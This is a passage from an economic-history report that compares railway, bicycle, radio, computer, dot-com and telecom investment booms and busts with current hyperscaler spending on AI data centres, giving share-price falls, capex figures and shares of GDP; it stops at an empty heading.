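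On 18 September 1873 the large New York banks refused to lend Cooke any more, and his bank closed. Other banks failed, and the New York Stock Exchange shut for ten days. Liberty Street Economics' *Crisis Chronicles* (2016), a history series from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also ties the American panics of 1837 and 1857 to railroad investments that went wrong. A list of technology busts that starts in 1873 therefore misses earlier ones.

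#### A bust with hardly any boom in shares

How far share prices fell in the 1870s depends on the measure. Advisor Perspectives' *The Market Crash of 1873 and the Depression That Wasn't* (2026) uses an index that includes dividends and adjusts for inflation. By that measure, investors lost about 13% between August 1873 and the low later that year, too small a loss to count as a bear market. Without dividends or an inflation adjustment, the standard long-run index of American share prices, which the economist Robert Shiller compiled from earlier sources, fell by nearly half between the spring of 1872 and June 1877.

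These results are compatible because share prices declined slowly for years, while dividends and falling consumer prices made up much of the loss for investors who kept their shares. The indexes cover all large American companies, but most of those were railroads.

Share prices rose little before the panic of 1873. Shiller's series, which begins in January 1871, gained only about 17% by its peak in 1872. Gains before then could add to that figure, but nothing in the series resembles the British boom of the 1840s. In *The Crisis of 1873*, Mixon (2008) found that the prices of railroad shares, bonds and options all reflected risk in a consistent way before the crisis, which he takes as evidence against a speculative mania. The boom was in construction and debt, so a test that looked only for a sharp rise in share prices would probably miss it.

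Bondholders suffered instead. Within two years of the panic, Ahamed writes, a third of all American railroad bonds had stopped paying interest, and construction of new lines had almost ceased. By 1876 about half of the railroad companies were in receivership, with a court-appointed manager running the business for its creditors, according to *The Panic of 1873* (2020), from the history blog Last Best Hope of Earth. The trains mostly kept running. Railroad building boomed again in the early 1880s and the early 1890s, and both booms also ended in busts.

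### The British bicycle boom of the 1890s

Better bicycles started the next British boom. Air-filled tyres, the diamond-shaped frame and seamless steel tubes made cycling cheaper and more comfortable, and by 1895 manufacturers could not keep up with demand. In April 1896 a group of promoters bought the Pneumatic Tyre Company for £3 million, ten times the face value of its shares, and soon sold it to the public as Dunlop for £5 million. At about the same time a rival tyre company announced a dividend of 100%, and the *Financial Times* reported that the market for cycle shares had "gone mad".

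Bicycle makers raised money mainly by selling shares, and most priced them at £1 to attract small investors. Promoters registered 70 bicycle corporations in 1895, 363 in 1896 and 238 in the first half of 1897, according to Quinn's *Squeezing the Bears* (2016). They did not sell all the shares they offered.

Bicycle share prices rose far faster than railway share prices had. In Quinn's *Technological Revolutions and Speculative Finance* (2016), an index weighted by company size rose by 262% between January and May 1896, then lost 76% by the end of 1898. A second index, weighted by share price, rose by 184% in Quinn and Turner's *Who Wins and Loses in a Bubble?* (2025). The early part of both indexes is less reliable because newspapers listed fewer than ten bicycle companies at the end of 1895, compared with 127 by the summer of 1897.

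The date of the turning point is also debatable. Both indexes peaked in May 1896, but the second index recovered to almost the same level in March 1897 before its final slide. The fall took about 31 months if it started in May 1896 and about 21 months if it started in March 1897. Large blue-chip shares were almost flat during this period.

Newspapers warned repeatedly that cycle shares were too expensive, and the law allowed short selling, in which investors bet on a fall by selling shares they do not own. Few did so on a large scale, and Quinn thinks fear of a "corner" was one reason. Suppose an investor promises to deliver 1,000 shares next month, planning to buy them for less before then. If someone else quietly buys all the available shares, she must buy from him at whatever price he chooses. Speculators cornered bicycle shares three times in 1896 and 1897, twice causing heavy losses.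 Shares that were easier to corner fell further later on, which suggests they had been overpriced. In Scheinkman and Xiong's theory, overpricing requires an obstacle to short selling, and the risk of a corner was one such obstacle.

Bicycle production exceeded demand in 1897, American competitors exported more and more bicycles to Britain, and the fashion for cycling faded. Dividends never came close to justifying the share prices of 1896. Quinn also tested Pástor and Veronesi's prediction that beta would rise and found no significant change. Neither railway nor bicycle shares in Britain, therefore, showed the pattern that Pástor and Veronesi found in American railroads and internet companies.

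Quinn and Turner studied the shareholder registers of 25 companies and found that directors and people in the cycle trade, who were among the best-informed investors, cut their holdings during the crash. Wealthy gentlemen living near a stock exchange held more of the shares afterwards. Of 141 actively traded bicycle companies, 113 had disappeared by 1910. Most of the long-term survivors moved into related products, as Rover did with cars and Triumph with motorcycles.

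### Radio, cars and electricity in the 1920s

Radio, cars and electricity spread among American households in the 1920s. Commercial radio broadcasting began in 1920, mass production made cars affordable and power companies connected millions of homes. Many investors bought shares "on margin", paying part of the price and borrowing the rest from a broker. Like a railway deposit, this let investors control a large investment with a small payment, but the broker could demand more cash as soon as prices fell. Loans to brokers exceeded $8 billion by the autumn of 1929.

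Shares in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), the favourite of the boom, rose from about $95 in March 1928 to about $505 in September 1929, adjusted for a later five-for-one split. RCA had never paid a dividend on these shares. By 1932 they had lost about 98% of their value, and shares in General Motors, the largest carmaker, had lost about 90%.

Electric utilities added another layer of borrowing through holding companies, whose business was to own other companies. For example, a power company might have $100 million of plant, half paid for with bonds and half with shares. A holding company buys all $50 million of the shares, raising half the money by selling its own bonds. A second holding company buys the first in the same way. The second company's owners now control $100 million of plant with $12.5 million of their own money, so a 12.5% fall in the plant's value wipes them out. Samuel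 Insull's utility empire, which had several such layers, collapsed in 1932.

The Dow Jones average of utility shares fell by nearly 90% between September 1929 and July 1932. The Dow Jones industrial average fell by about 89% over almost the same period, so there is no sign that utility shares did much worse than the wider market. These losses reflect the Great Depression at least as much as any overpricing of technology, and are therefore a poor guide to how badly technology booms usually end.

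The technologies kept spreading while many of their makers disappeared. The United States had 108 carmakers when car ownership first took off in the 1920s, and three dominated the industry by the 1950s. In 1935 Congress ordered the most complicated utility holding companies to be broken up, but the power stations stayed in use.

### Electronics and computers, 1959 to 1984

The transistor and the space race drew American investors to electronics at the end of the 1950s. Small companies sold shares to the public for the first time, often under names ending in "-tron" or "-onics". Boonton Electronics, for example, sold units of one share and one warrant (a right to buy another share) for $5.50 in March 1961. The units more than doubled in price on the first day and reached $24.50 that year, according to figures the US Securities and Exchange Commission later published. In 1962, buyers were offering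 $1.63, which was 93% less. Boonton was one small company, so its fall doesn't show how far the industry fell. The whole market also fell sharply, with the S&P 500 dropping about 28% between December 1961 and June 1962.

Computers were fashionable by the late 1960s. IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, let customers run the same programs on small and large machines, and businesses bought computers in growing numbers. Leasing companies borrowed money to buy the machines and rented them out, while software and data-processing firms sold shares to the public. Ross Perot's Electronic Data Systems went public at $16.50 a share in September 1968 and was trading at about ten times that price by early 1970.

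Rising interest rates and a weakening economy ended the boom. The S&P 500 lost 36% between November 1968 and May 1970, and computer shares lost far more. Perot's paper fortune shrank by roughly $450 million in one day in April 1970. Ten leading computer shares had lost about 80% on average by then, according to a tally that the consultant Max Shapiro published in early 1971. He chose shares that had been market favourites, so a full index of the industry would probably show a smaller fall. General Electric sold its computer business in 1970, and RCA left the business the following year.

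The personal computer brought the next boom. IBM launched its version in August 1981. A year later, interest rates were falling and share prices started to climb. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite rose by 107% between August 1982 and June 1983, then fell by 32% by July 1984. The index also included banks and insurers, so both figures probably understate the swing in computer shares.

Makers of hard-disk drives went through a much larger swing. William Sahlman and Howard Stevenson of Harvard Business School found that investors valued twelve of them at about $5.4 billion in mid-1983 and $1.4 billion at the end of 1984. Venture capital funds had backed 43 drive makers in all. Many of their plans depended on winning a large share of the same market, much as railway promoters in 1845 had counted on the same passengers. Demand for disk drives kept growing, but most of the manufacturers eventually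 closed or were bought by rivals.

### The price record

Broad indexes exist for only some of these booms, and a single popular share nearly always rises and falls further than its industry as a whole. RCA's 98% fall and the British railways' 66% fall therefore do not show that booms became more violent between the 1840s and the 1920s. In the table, "about" marks a rounded or less certain figure, and a dash means no reliable starting price is available. Falls run from peak to low point unless the last column gives a different period.

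| Boom and measure | Start | Peak | Low | Rise | Fall | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, all shares (Campbell and Turner) | Jan 1843 | Aug 1845 | Apr 1850 | 98% | 66% | New companies keep joining the index |
| British railways, established lines (Campbell) | Jan 1843 | Aug 1845 | Dec 1850 | 72% | 58% | Fall runs to the end of the data, not to the low |
| US railroads, long-run share index (Shiller) | Jan 1871 | Spring 1872 | Jun 1877 | About 17% | About 47% | Data start after the boom began; includes other industries |
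| British bicycles, weighted by company size (Quinn) | Jan 1896 | May 1896 | Dec 1898 | 262% | 76% | Fewer than ten companies at the start |
| British bicycles, weighted by share price (Quinn and Turner) | Jan 1896 | May 1896 | Jan 1899 | 184% | 74% | Second peak in March 1897, almost as high |
| Radio: RCA only | Mar 1928 | Sep 1929 | 1932 | About 430% | About 98% | One share; its rise began before 1928 |
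| US electric utilities, Dow Jones average | – | Sep 1929 | Jul 1932 | – | About 89% | Whole market fell by about as much |
| Electronics: Boonton only | Mar 1961 | 1961 | 1962 | About 345% | About 93% | One small new company |
| US computers, ten leading shares (Shapiro) | – | Late 1960s | 1970 | – | About 80% | Chosen because they had been favourites |
| US technology, Nasdaq Composite | Aug 1982 | Jun 1983 | Jul 1984 | 107% | 32% | Includes banks and insurers |
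| US disk-drive makers, total value | – | Mid-1983 | End of 1984 | – | About 74% | Twelve companies; fall runs to the end of 1984 |

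## What happened in the internet and telecom boom of 1995 to 2002?

During the boom of the late 1990s, investors paid ever higher prices for shares in internet and other technology companies, while telecom companies built far more network capacity than their customers needed. Share prices peaked in March 2000, but telecom companies spent more that year than in any other and cut back only afterward.

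### The rise in technology shares

The Nasdaq Composite rose about 570%, from about 752 at the start of 1995 to a record close of 5,048.62 on 10 March 2000. It more than doubled in the last twelve months of the boom. Some accounts give a gain of about 400%, which fits measuring from the end of 1995, when the index stood at 1,052.

Shares in companies that did business only on the internet rose much faster. Ofek and Richardson (2003), in *DotCom Mania*, calculated that they returned over 1,000% between early 1998 and February 2000. Many of these companies were new to the stock market. Schultz (2006), in *Downward Sloping Demand Curves, the Supply of Shares*, counted 456 American internet companies that first sold shares to the public between 1996 and 2000.

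A new company typically sold only about a fifth of its shares to the public. Founders, employees and venture capital funds kept the rest and agreed not to sell for a set period, usually six months, called a lock-up. Schultz estimates that about 15% of the shares available for trading changed hands every day between July 1998 and the peak, so the average buyer held a share for about seven trading days.

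### Did the end of lock-ups cause the crash?

Ofek and Richardson argue that lock-ups helped create the high prices and that their expiry helped end them. Short sellers must first borrow shares, and few were available. Prices therefore reflected mainly the views of optimists, much as in Scheinkman and Xiong's theory. Option prices support this account. In February 2000, 36% of the option pairs they examined for internet companies implied a share price below the stock market price, compared with 24% for other companies. Traders would normally close such a gap by short selling.

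When a lock-up ended, the supply of tradable shares could grow fivefold. Schultz estimates that insiders became free to sell more than $200 billion of internet shares between December 1999 and March 2000, as the market was peaking. Internet shares then lost 58% of their value between 10 March and 17 April, including 15% on 14 April alone.

Schultz found that shares still under lock-up fell further during those five weeks than shares whose lock-ups had ended, which counts against this explanation despite the seemingly convincing timing. When a lock-up ended, the company's shares lost about 7% relative to the market over six days, far too little to explain the crash. Ofek and Richardson suggest that falling prices for newly unlocked shares could have shaken investors' faith in other shares. Schultz's comparison doesn't rule this out, but he also found that the index's daily losses had little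 to do with the number of shares unlocked that day.

Several other things went wrong in the spring of 2000. The Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates since June 1999, and a judge ruled against Microsoft in an antitrust case on 3 April. On 20 March, *Barron's* magazine reported that at least 51 of 207 internet companies would run out of cash within a year. Companies that lost money on every sale had relied on selling more shares to stay open, so a fall in share prices could itself put them out of business. The online pet shop Pets.com listed its shares in February 2000 and announced in November that it was closing.

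### Laying cable for traffic that never came

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American phone markets to competition. It required established local companies to lease parts of their networks to newcomers, and it let local and long-distance companies enter each other's markets. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom from 1997 and attributes it to changes in technology and regulation.

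The best-known spending figures come from *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* (Doms, 2004), which adds up the accounts of publicly traded telecom companies. Their capital spending rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002. The figures also imply that spending was already growing before the Act, from about $42 billion in 1994. They include some building abroad and leave out companies without listed shares.

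Companies that specialised in long-distance fibre-optic networks increased their spending the most. Four companies had nationwide fibre networks in 1990 and ten had them in 2000. The country's fibre routes grew from 143,000 miles in 1996 to 320,000 miles in 2000. Chicago and Minneapolis each went from about five long-distance fibre companies in 1990 to twenty. Companies dug up the same streets in Washington so often that the mayor temporarily banned new trenches, Gerena reported for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond.

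Builders justified this expansion by claiming that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. Executives at WorldCom and other network companies repeated versions of this claim, as did the US Commerce Department in 1998, though Doms found its original source hard to verify. Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman found that traffic had grown about that fast only briefly, in 1995 and 1996, and then roughly doubled each year.

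Over four years, traffic grows 16-fold if it doubles every year and about 25,000-fold if it doubles every hundred days. A company that planned its network for the faster rate would have expected over 1,500 times as much traffic as actually arrived.

#### How much of the fibre was wasted?

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2002 that companies were using only 2.7% of the fibre they had laid, citing the research firm TeleGeography. *Everyone’s wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop* (Smith, 2025) reports that 85% to 95% of the fibre laid in the 1990s was still unused four years after the crash.

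These percentages exaggerate the waste, because digging a trench costs much more than putting extra fibre in it. Suppose a mile of trench costs $100,000 and each strand of fibre adds $500. A company that lays 100 strands spends $150,000. If it only ever needs ten, 90% of its fibre is unused, but it has wasted only $45,000, or 30% of its money. Laying spare strands could be sensible, since digging the trench again would cost far more.

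Better equipment also left fibre idle. Engineers learned to send many colours of light down one strand at once, each carrying its own stream of data, so the same traffic needed fewer strands. Companies lost more money by building the same route twenty times. As in the example of the two data centres, each company hoped to win most of the market by building first, but they could not all succeed.

### How the two booms fed each other

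The share boom helped telecom companies raise money. Fast-growing internet companies made the traffic forecasts easier to believe, and investors who believed them bought telecom shares and bonds. WorldCom also used its highly valued shares to buy other companies, including the much larger phone company MCI in 1998.

Telecom spending in turn supported technology shares. Phone companies bought switches and fibre-optic equipment from Nasdaq-listed manufacturers such as Cisco and Ciena. The manufacturers' fast-rising sales seemed to confirm that the internet was growing as quickly as its enthusiasts believed.

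Equipment makers financed some of these sales themselves by lending to customers who could not easily borrow elsewhere, a practice called vendor financing. For example, a manufacturer might lend a start-up $100 million to buy switches that cost $60 million to make. The manufacturer would report $100 million of sales and $40 million of profit, although it had received no cash from outside. If the start-up failed before repaying anything, the manufacturer would lose the $60 million it spent making the switches.

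Lucent, then the largest American maker of telecom equipment, had committed to about $8 billion of customer loans and guarantees by 2000. In 1998 it had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one customer, Winstar, which connected office buildings by radio. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more.

Internet companies bought little of the equipment. Venture capital investment outside health care and biotechnology jumped from nearly $18 billion in 1998 to nearly $98 billion in 2000. But Doms calculates that if start-ups spent 5% of that money on computers, software and communications equipment, they accounted for only 4.5% of the growth in American businesses' spending on such goods between 1999 and 2000. A second estimate, based on employment, puts their share of the growth from 1995 to 2000 at 6.5%. The two booms were therefore linked mainly by investors' expectations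 and the supply of money.

### Why spending kept rising after share prices fell

Different kinds of spending turned down at different times, but all of them did so after the Nasdaq fell. The dates for total equipment spending come from McCarthy's *What Investment Patterns across Equipment and Industries Tell Us*, and the dates for Cisco come from its quarterly accounts.

| Measure | High point | Time after the Nasdaq peak |
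|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite | 10 March 2000 | – |
| US business spending on all equipment and software | Mid-2000 | About 4 months |
| Cisco's quarterly sales | Quarter ending January 2001 | About 10 months |
| Telecom companies' capex (Doms) | 2000 as a whole | Annual figures cannot show the month |

Spending on communications equipment rose 29% during 2000, mostly while share prices were falling, and dropped 21% during 2001. Cisco's sales fell 30% in a single quarter in early 2001, and it wrote off about $2.2 billion of parts and products it no longer expected to sell.

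The delay arose partly because companies had already raised the money. A company that raised $2.4 billion in February 2000 and spent $100 million a month could keep building until February 2002 without selling another share. Companies were also reluctant to stop early because a half-finished network earns almost nothing and a rival might finish first. British railway companies had faced the same problem, and their construction spending peaked about two years after their share prices.

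Managers also had reason to doubt that the boom was over. The Nasdaq fell 37% between 10 March and 23 May 2000, but by 17 July it had climbed 35% and was only 15% below its record. That summer, demand for network equipment was so strong that manufacturers struggled to find enough parts. In the autumn of 2000, record spending would have looked like good evidence that the industry was healthy, although share prices had been falling for months.

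McCarthy gives another reason why computer and software spending slowed before telecom spending did. Businesses had finished replacing old systems that might fail when the date changed to 2000. Doms thinks this mattered little. Such work peaked in 1998, when it accounted for about $8 billion of the roughly $305 billion that businesses spent on computers, software and communications equipment.

Outside telecoms, Doms found little sign of overbuilding. Because computer prices were falling so fast, a Federal Reserve model that assumes firms buy the most profitable amount of equipment predicted that technology investment would grow 24.4% a year from 1994 to 1998, after inflation. It grew 25.2% a year. For 2001, the model predicted a 7.9% rise, but investment fell 7.8%. Doms estimated that telecom companies accounted for more than two-thirds of the fall in American technology spending that year.

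### The long fall and the bankruptcies

The Nasdaq fell to its low of 1,114 on 9 October 2002, 78% below its peak and back to its August 1996 level. The rise had taken a little over five years and the fall took 31 months. Judging whether cycles are getting faster requires comparing these times with those of other booms.

Several rallies after the first crash could have led investors to think the index had reached its bottom. After rising in summer 2000, it gained 41% between 4 April and 22 May 2001 and 45% between 21 September 2001 and 4 January 2002. It fell to a new low after each rally.

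The telecom companies' debts made their collapse worse. Once investors stopped buying their bonds, companies with too few customers could neither finish their networks nor pay interest on their existing debt. At least 23 telecom companies went bankrupt, and bond investors recovered little more than 20% of their money. Equipment makers suffered as orders fell sharply. Shares in Corning, the largest producer of optical fibre, fell from nearly $100 in 2000 to about $1 in 2002, according to Smith.

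Global Crossing, which had built a fibre network linking several continents, filed for bankruptcy on 28 January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. That August, two Asian companies agreed to buy a majority of the business for $250 million. The cables kept working, but their new owners had paid a small fraction of the cost of laying them.

WorldCom filed for bankruptcy on 21 July 2002, in what was then the largest American bankruptcy. A month earlier it had admitted to recording $3.8 billion of running costs as capex. Running costs reduce profit immediately, while capex reduces it gradually over many years, so the misreporting made WorldCom look profitable. It also inflated the company's reported capex for 2001 and early 2002, so figures based on the original accounts make the industry's cutback look slower than it was.

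### Could anyone justify the prices of March 2000?

Pástor and Veronesi argue in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2004; final version 2006) that a rational investor could have paid the Nasdaq prices of the time, because uncertainty about growth makes a share more valuable. In the earlier example, that uncertainty raised the price of a share paying a $6 dividend from $100 to $133.

They give the example of a share that costs 50 times next year's dividend when investors require a 20% return. If investors know the growth rate, dividends must grow 18% a year to justify that price, because 1 ÷ (0.20 − 0.18) = 50. If investors are unsure and consider every growth rate within about 7 percentage points of their best guess equally likely, a best guess of only 13% justifies the same price.

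This example depends heavily on a few extreme outcomes. The range of possible growth rates reaches 19.99%, and the formula produces very large values when growth is that close to the required return. If investors rule out growth above 19%, the share is worth only about 20 times its dividend.

The full model avoids this problem by assuming that competition will eventually wipe out unusually high profits, after 20 years on average. It is meant to explain why Nasdaq companies were worth 8.55 times their book value. In one version, investors expect Nasdaq companies to earn 3 percentage points a year more on book value than companies on the older American exchanges, and they require shares in general to return 3 percentage points more than safe investments. The model then gives a price of 4.87 times book value if investors are certain about the profit advantage, and the actual 8.55 if their estimate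 of it has a standard deviation of 3.38 percentage points.

Pástor and Veronesi judge whether so much uncertainty is believable by comparing the price swings it would cause with the real ones. Their model implies annual volatility of about 47%, and the Nasdaq's actual volatility was between 41% and 47%. However, large price swings do not prove that investors were rationally uncertain, because overconfident traders who kept changing their minds could also have caused them.

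The assumption about profits is also demanding. At the end of 1999, Nasdaq companies were earning about 10% a year on book value and companies on the older exchanges nearly 19%, so investors had to expect this large gap to reverse. Pástor and Veronesi note that analysts forecast much faster earnings growth for Nasdaq companies. But if investors expected Nasdaq's advantage in profitability to last 15 years instead of 20, it would have to be about 5 percentage points instead of 3.

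Ofek and Richardson reached the opposite conclusion about pure internet companies. In *The Valuation and Market Rationality of Internet Stock Prices* (2002), they studied 400 of them, which together were losing money. Even on the generous assumption that each company already had the same profit margin as an established company in a similar business, investors were paying 605 times annual profit.

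For this ratio to fall from 605 to a more normal 20 within ten years, with all profits reinvested, profits would have to outgrow investors' required return by a factor of about 30, or 40.6% a year. If investors required a 16% return, profits would have to grow by 63% a year for a decade. Among American companies from 1951 to 1998, growth of 31% a year over ten years was enough to reach the top 2%.

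Pástor and Veronesi object that this calculation treats growth as known, when uncertainty would lower the growth rate that investors needed to expect. But their model can explain the prices of some companies that Ofek and Richardson had in mind, such as Amazon and the travel site Priceline, only with an amount of uncertainty that Pástor and Veronesi themselves consider implausible. The case for rational pricing is therefore reasonable for the Nasdaq as a whole, which included profitable giants such as Microsoft and Intel, but weak for the pure internet companies, which were a small part of the market.

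### How long the recovery took

The Nasdaq did not close above its March 2000 record until 23 April 2015, more than 15 years later. Adjusted for inflation, but not counting dividends, it did not pass that record until about the start of 2018.

In *Was the 1999-2000 tech "bubble" a bubble?*, the economist Scott Sumner objects to judging the boom by its highest point, which lasted only a few days. The choice of date matters a great deal, since someone who bought the index in March 1999, at less than half its peak price, had recovered any losses by late 2006.

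Some leading companies' shares took much longer to recover than others. Amazon's fell 94% from their December 1999 peak and regained it in October 2009. Microsoft's took until October 2016. Cisco was briefly the most valuable company in the world in March 2000, and its shares did not close above their old record until December 2025. Its annual profit per share had risen about sevenfold by then, but buyers at the peak had paid more than 200 times a year's profit.

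## How does the scale of AI investment compare with earlier booms?

The largest AI builders are spending about twice as large a share of American GDP as telecom companies did in 2000. Railway spending took a much larger share of GDP at its peaks in Britain and the United States, so the AI boom is larger than the telecom boom but not the largest on record. These comparisons help assess whether booms are getting larger, but whether they are building up faster depends on how quickly spending has grown.

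### What the hyperscalers spend

Wachter and Wachter collected the five hyperscalers' capex from company accounts up to 2025. Their figures for 2026 are mostly the companies' own forecasts, and those for 2027 are the Wachters' estimates. All figures are in billions of dollars.

| Year | Amazon | Alphabet | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | **155** |
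| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | **150** |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | **226** |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | **381** |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | **755** |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | **1,090** |

The total grew by 51% in 2024 and 69% in 2025, and the forecast for 2026 implies a further 98%. The 98% figure is too high because the 2025 total includes Microsoft's spending for the year to June and Oracle's for the year to May, which leaves out later months when spending was rising fast. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $400 billion in calendar 2025, according to Quartz's *The AI arms race is set to top $650 billion this year*. They now expect to spend about $730 billion in 2026, an increase of just over 80%.

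Amazon spent $79 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet $51 billion, Microsoft $45 billion and Meta $35 billion. Their total of just over $210 billion was 84% more than a year earlier, as Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX*. Their combined forecast for the year has risen from about $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion. Microsoft trimmed its forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply, according to Chittum (2026) in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

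Oracle expects to spend $90 billion to $95 billion in its financial year to May 2027, Holloway (2026) reports in *Oracle Q1 Results*. That brings the five companies' total for 2026 to roughly $800 billion. In the quarter to August, Oracle's capex was $28.5 billion and its revenue was $19.3 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026). A year earlier, in an article republished by Advisor Perspectives, the Bloomberg columnist Justin Fox calculated that Oracle was putting 46.5% of its revenue into capex and noted that WorldCom never reached that level in the 1990s.

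Analysts expect the four larger companies to spend $1.04 trillion in 2027, according to a November report by the investment bank Jefferies, covered by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026). The Wachters' estimates for the same four companies add up to $985 billion. But Jefferies strategist Christopher Wood thinks the spending race may peak in 2026 or at least pause.

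### How much of American GDP is that?

Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' capex at 0.6% of American GDP in 2022, 1.2% in 2025 and 2.4% in 2026, and estimate that it will reach 3.4% in 2027. The October forecasts of $800 billion raise the 2026 figure to about 2.5% of their projected GDP of $31.5 trillion. The same companies accounted for 3.3% of all private investment in buildings, equipment and software in 2022 and are on course for about 14% in 2026.

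Some estimates of AI investment as a share of GDP divide worldwide spending by the GDP of one country. Spending in the United States can instead be compared with American GDP. The research firm TS Lombard expects the world to spend $800 billion on AI and data centres in 2026, with more than 80% going to the United States, according to Roeloffs (2026) in *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*. The American share is about $640 billion, or 2% of American GDP. Worldwide spending can also be compared with world GDP, which is roughly $120 trillion. The research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese cloud companies to spend $957 billion in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. That is about 0.8% of world GDP.

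Hyperscalers' capex also includes spending that has little to do with AI. Amazon, for example, builds warehouses and satellites, and only $51 billion of its $79 billion in third-quarter capex went to its cloud division. Subtracting the $155 billion that hyperscalers spent in 2022, as a rough estimate of ordinary spending, leaves about $645 billion in 2026, or 2% of GDP. If 80% of that is spent in the United States, the share is about 1.6%.

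That correction could go too far, because capex leaves out a growing part of the build-out. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warn in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that hyperscalers increasingly rent data centres, and that the landlord's spending does not appear in the tenant's capex. Meta, for example, owns only 20% of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost $41 billion, and will rent the data centres once they open. The table also omits smaller builders. Wachter and Wachter estimate that Elon Musk's xAI and four specialist data-centre companies spent about $38 billion in 2025, a tenth as much as the five hyperscalers.

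National statistics can be used to check these estimates without relying on company accounts. The research group Epoch AI adds up American spending on data-centre construction, networking equipment and computers, counting only the computer spending above its pre-2023 trend. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the total at 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $133 billion worldwide that quarter, or 1.7% of American GDP at an annual rate. Building abroad would explain roughly the difference between the two figures.

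Spending has grown since then. The four companies' forecasts imply an average of about $183 billion a quarter over 2026, 37% more than in the first quarter. If Epoch AI's total grew by the same proportion, it would average about 1.9% of GDP for the year, close to TS Lombard's 2%. Both estimates are uncertain. Epoch acknowledges that some of the above-trend computer spending may be unrelated to data centres, and that companies may have cut other computer purchases to pay for AI, which would hide some of the increase.

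### What share did earlier booms take?

The British railway boom was probably the largest relative to the size of the economy. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, or about 7% of British GDP, which historical estimates put at roughly £600 million to £650 million that year. The same share of American GDP today would be about $2.2 trillion a year.

Published estimates of American railroad investment range from about 2% to 6% of GDP, mainly because some are averages and others are peaks. Ahamed calculates that railroad construction averaged 2.5% of GDP in the 1870s and 1880s and reached nearly 5% in the early 1870s, when companies were spending $400 million a year. Fox found an average of 2.4% and a peak of nearly 6%, using data that the economist Melville Ulmer published in 1960. The peaks differ more than the averages because a single year's share is sensitive to how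 historians reconstruct both spending and GDP. For example, $400 million is 5% of an $8 billion GDP but 6% of a $6.7 billion GDP.

Comparisons of AI with railroads often use only one of these numbers. The venture investor Tunguz uses a railroad peak of 6.0% of GDP, which makes AI look small. TS Lombard's analysts expect AI to overtake the railroads as the biggest infrastructure project in American history. AI spending is already larger in dollars, and in 2027 it may exceed the railroads' average share of GDP. It is still far below their peak share, and even further below their total. The railroads' average of 2.4% over twenty years adds up to 48% of one year's GDP, whereas the hyperscalers' capex from 2024 to 2027 adds up to about 8%, even if the estimate for 2027 is correct.

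There is much less evidence on electrification in the 1920s. The website Aigazine puts investment at 4% of GDP, which would have been over $4 billion in 1929. American power companies were then spending roughly $1 billion a year on construction, or about 1% of GDP. The 4% figure can be right only if it also includes a lot of other spending, such as on factory motors, house wiring and appliances. Aigazine also places the railroads' 6% peak in the 1880s, about a decade late, so its figure for electricity deserves little weight.

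Estimates of telecom spending at its peak in 2000 range from 1.0% to 1.5% of GDP. Fox cites 1.0%, from the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky, while Wachter and Wachter use about 1.5%. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026), by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, gives 1.2%. Doms's figures support Slok's estimate, since listed telecom companies spent $121 billion in 2000, or 1.2% of American GDP of about $10.3 trillion. The 1.5% estimate implies spending of about $154 billion, so it presumably includes companies that Doms left out.

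Telecom investment peaked at roughly $200 billion a year in today's prices, according to Quartz, so the four largest AI builders are spending more than three and a half times as much. As a share of GDP, though, all five hyperscalers together are spending only about twice as much as telecom companies did.

The 1990s boom extended beyond telecom, as businesses in every industry also bought computers and software. Investment in all information technology rose from 3% of GDP in 1995 to nearly 5% in 2000, according to Ahamed. Fox puts the peak at 4.6%, in the last quarter of 2000, and found that the same measure had climbed back to 4.4% by the second quarter of 2025. AI had not yet lifted total technology investment above its 2000 record. A narrower measure, covering data centres, computers and software, has reached a record of about 3.5% of GDP, according to the economics newsletter Apricitas.

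The 4.6% figure includes every office computer and accounting program, so it is not directly comparable with AI's share. The increases are easier to compare. Spending on information technology rose by nearly 2 percentage points of GDP in the five years to 2000, and the hyperscalers' capex has risen by about the same amount in the four years since 2022. The AI increase is smaller if it includes only spending inside the United States.

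| Boom | Period | Share of GDP | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1847 | About 7% | GDP is a reconstruction |
| US railroads | Early 1870s peak | 5% to 6% | GDP is a reconstruction |
| US railroads | Average for 1870s and 1880s | About 2.4% | Mixes booms with busts |
| US electrification | 1920s | About 1% for power companies | Leaves out wiring, motors and appliances |
| US telecom | 2000 | About 1.2% | Includes some building abroad |
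| All US information technology | Late 2000 | 4.6% | Includes ordinary office computers and software |
| Hyperscalers, worldwide spending | 2026 | About 2.5% of US GDP | Includes foreign and non-AI spending |
| AI and data centres in the US | 2026 | About 2% | Partly a forecast |
| Hyperscalers, worldwide spending | 2027 | 3.1% to 3.4% of US GDP | Entirely a forecast |

The shares fall from the railways to telecom and then rise with AI, so the claim that booms keep getting larger holds only for the last two in the table.

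### Is spending rising faster than before?

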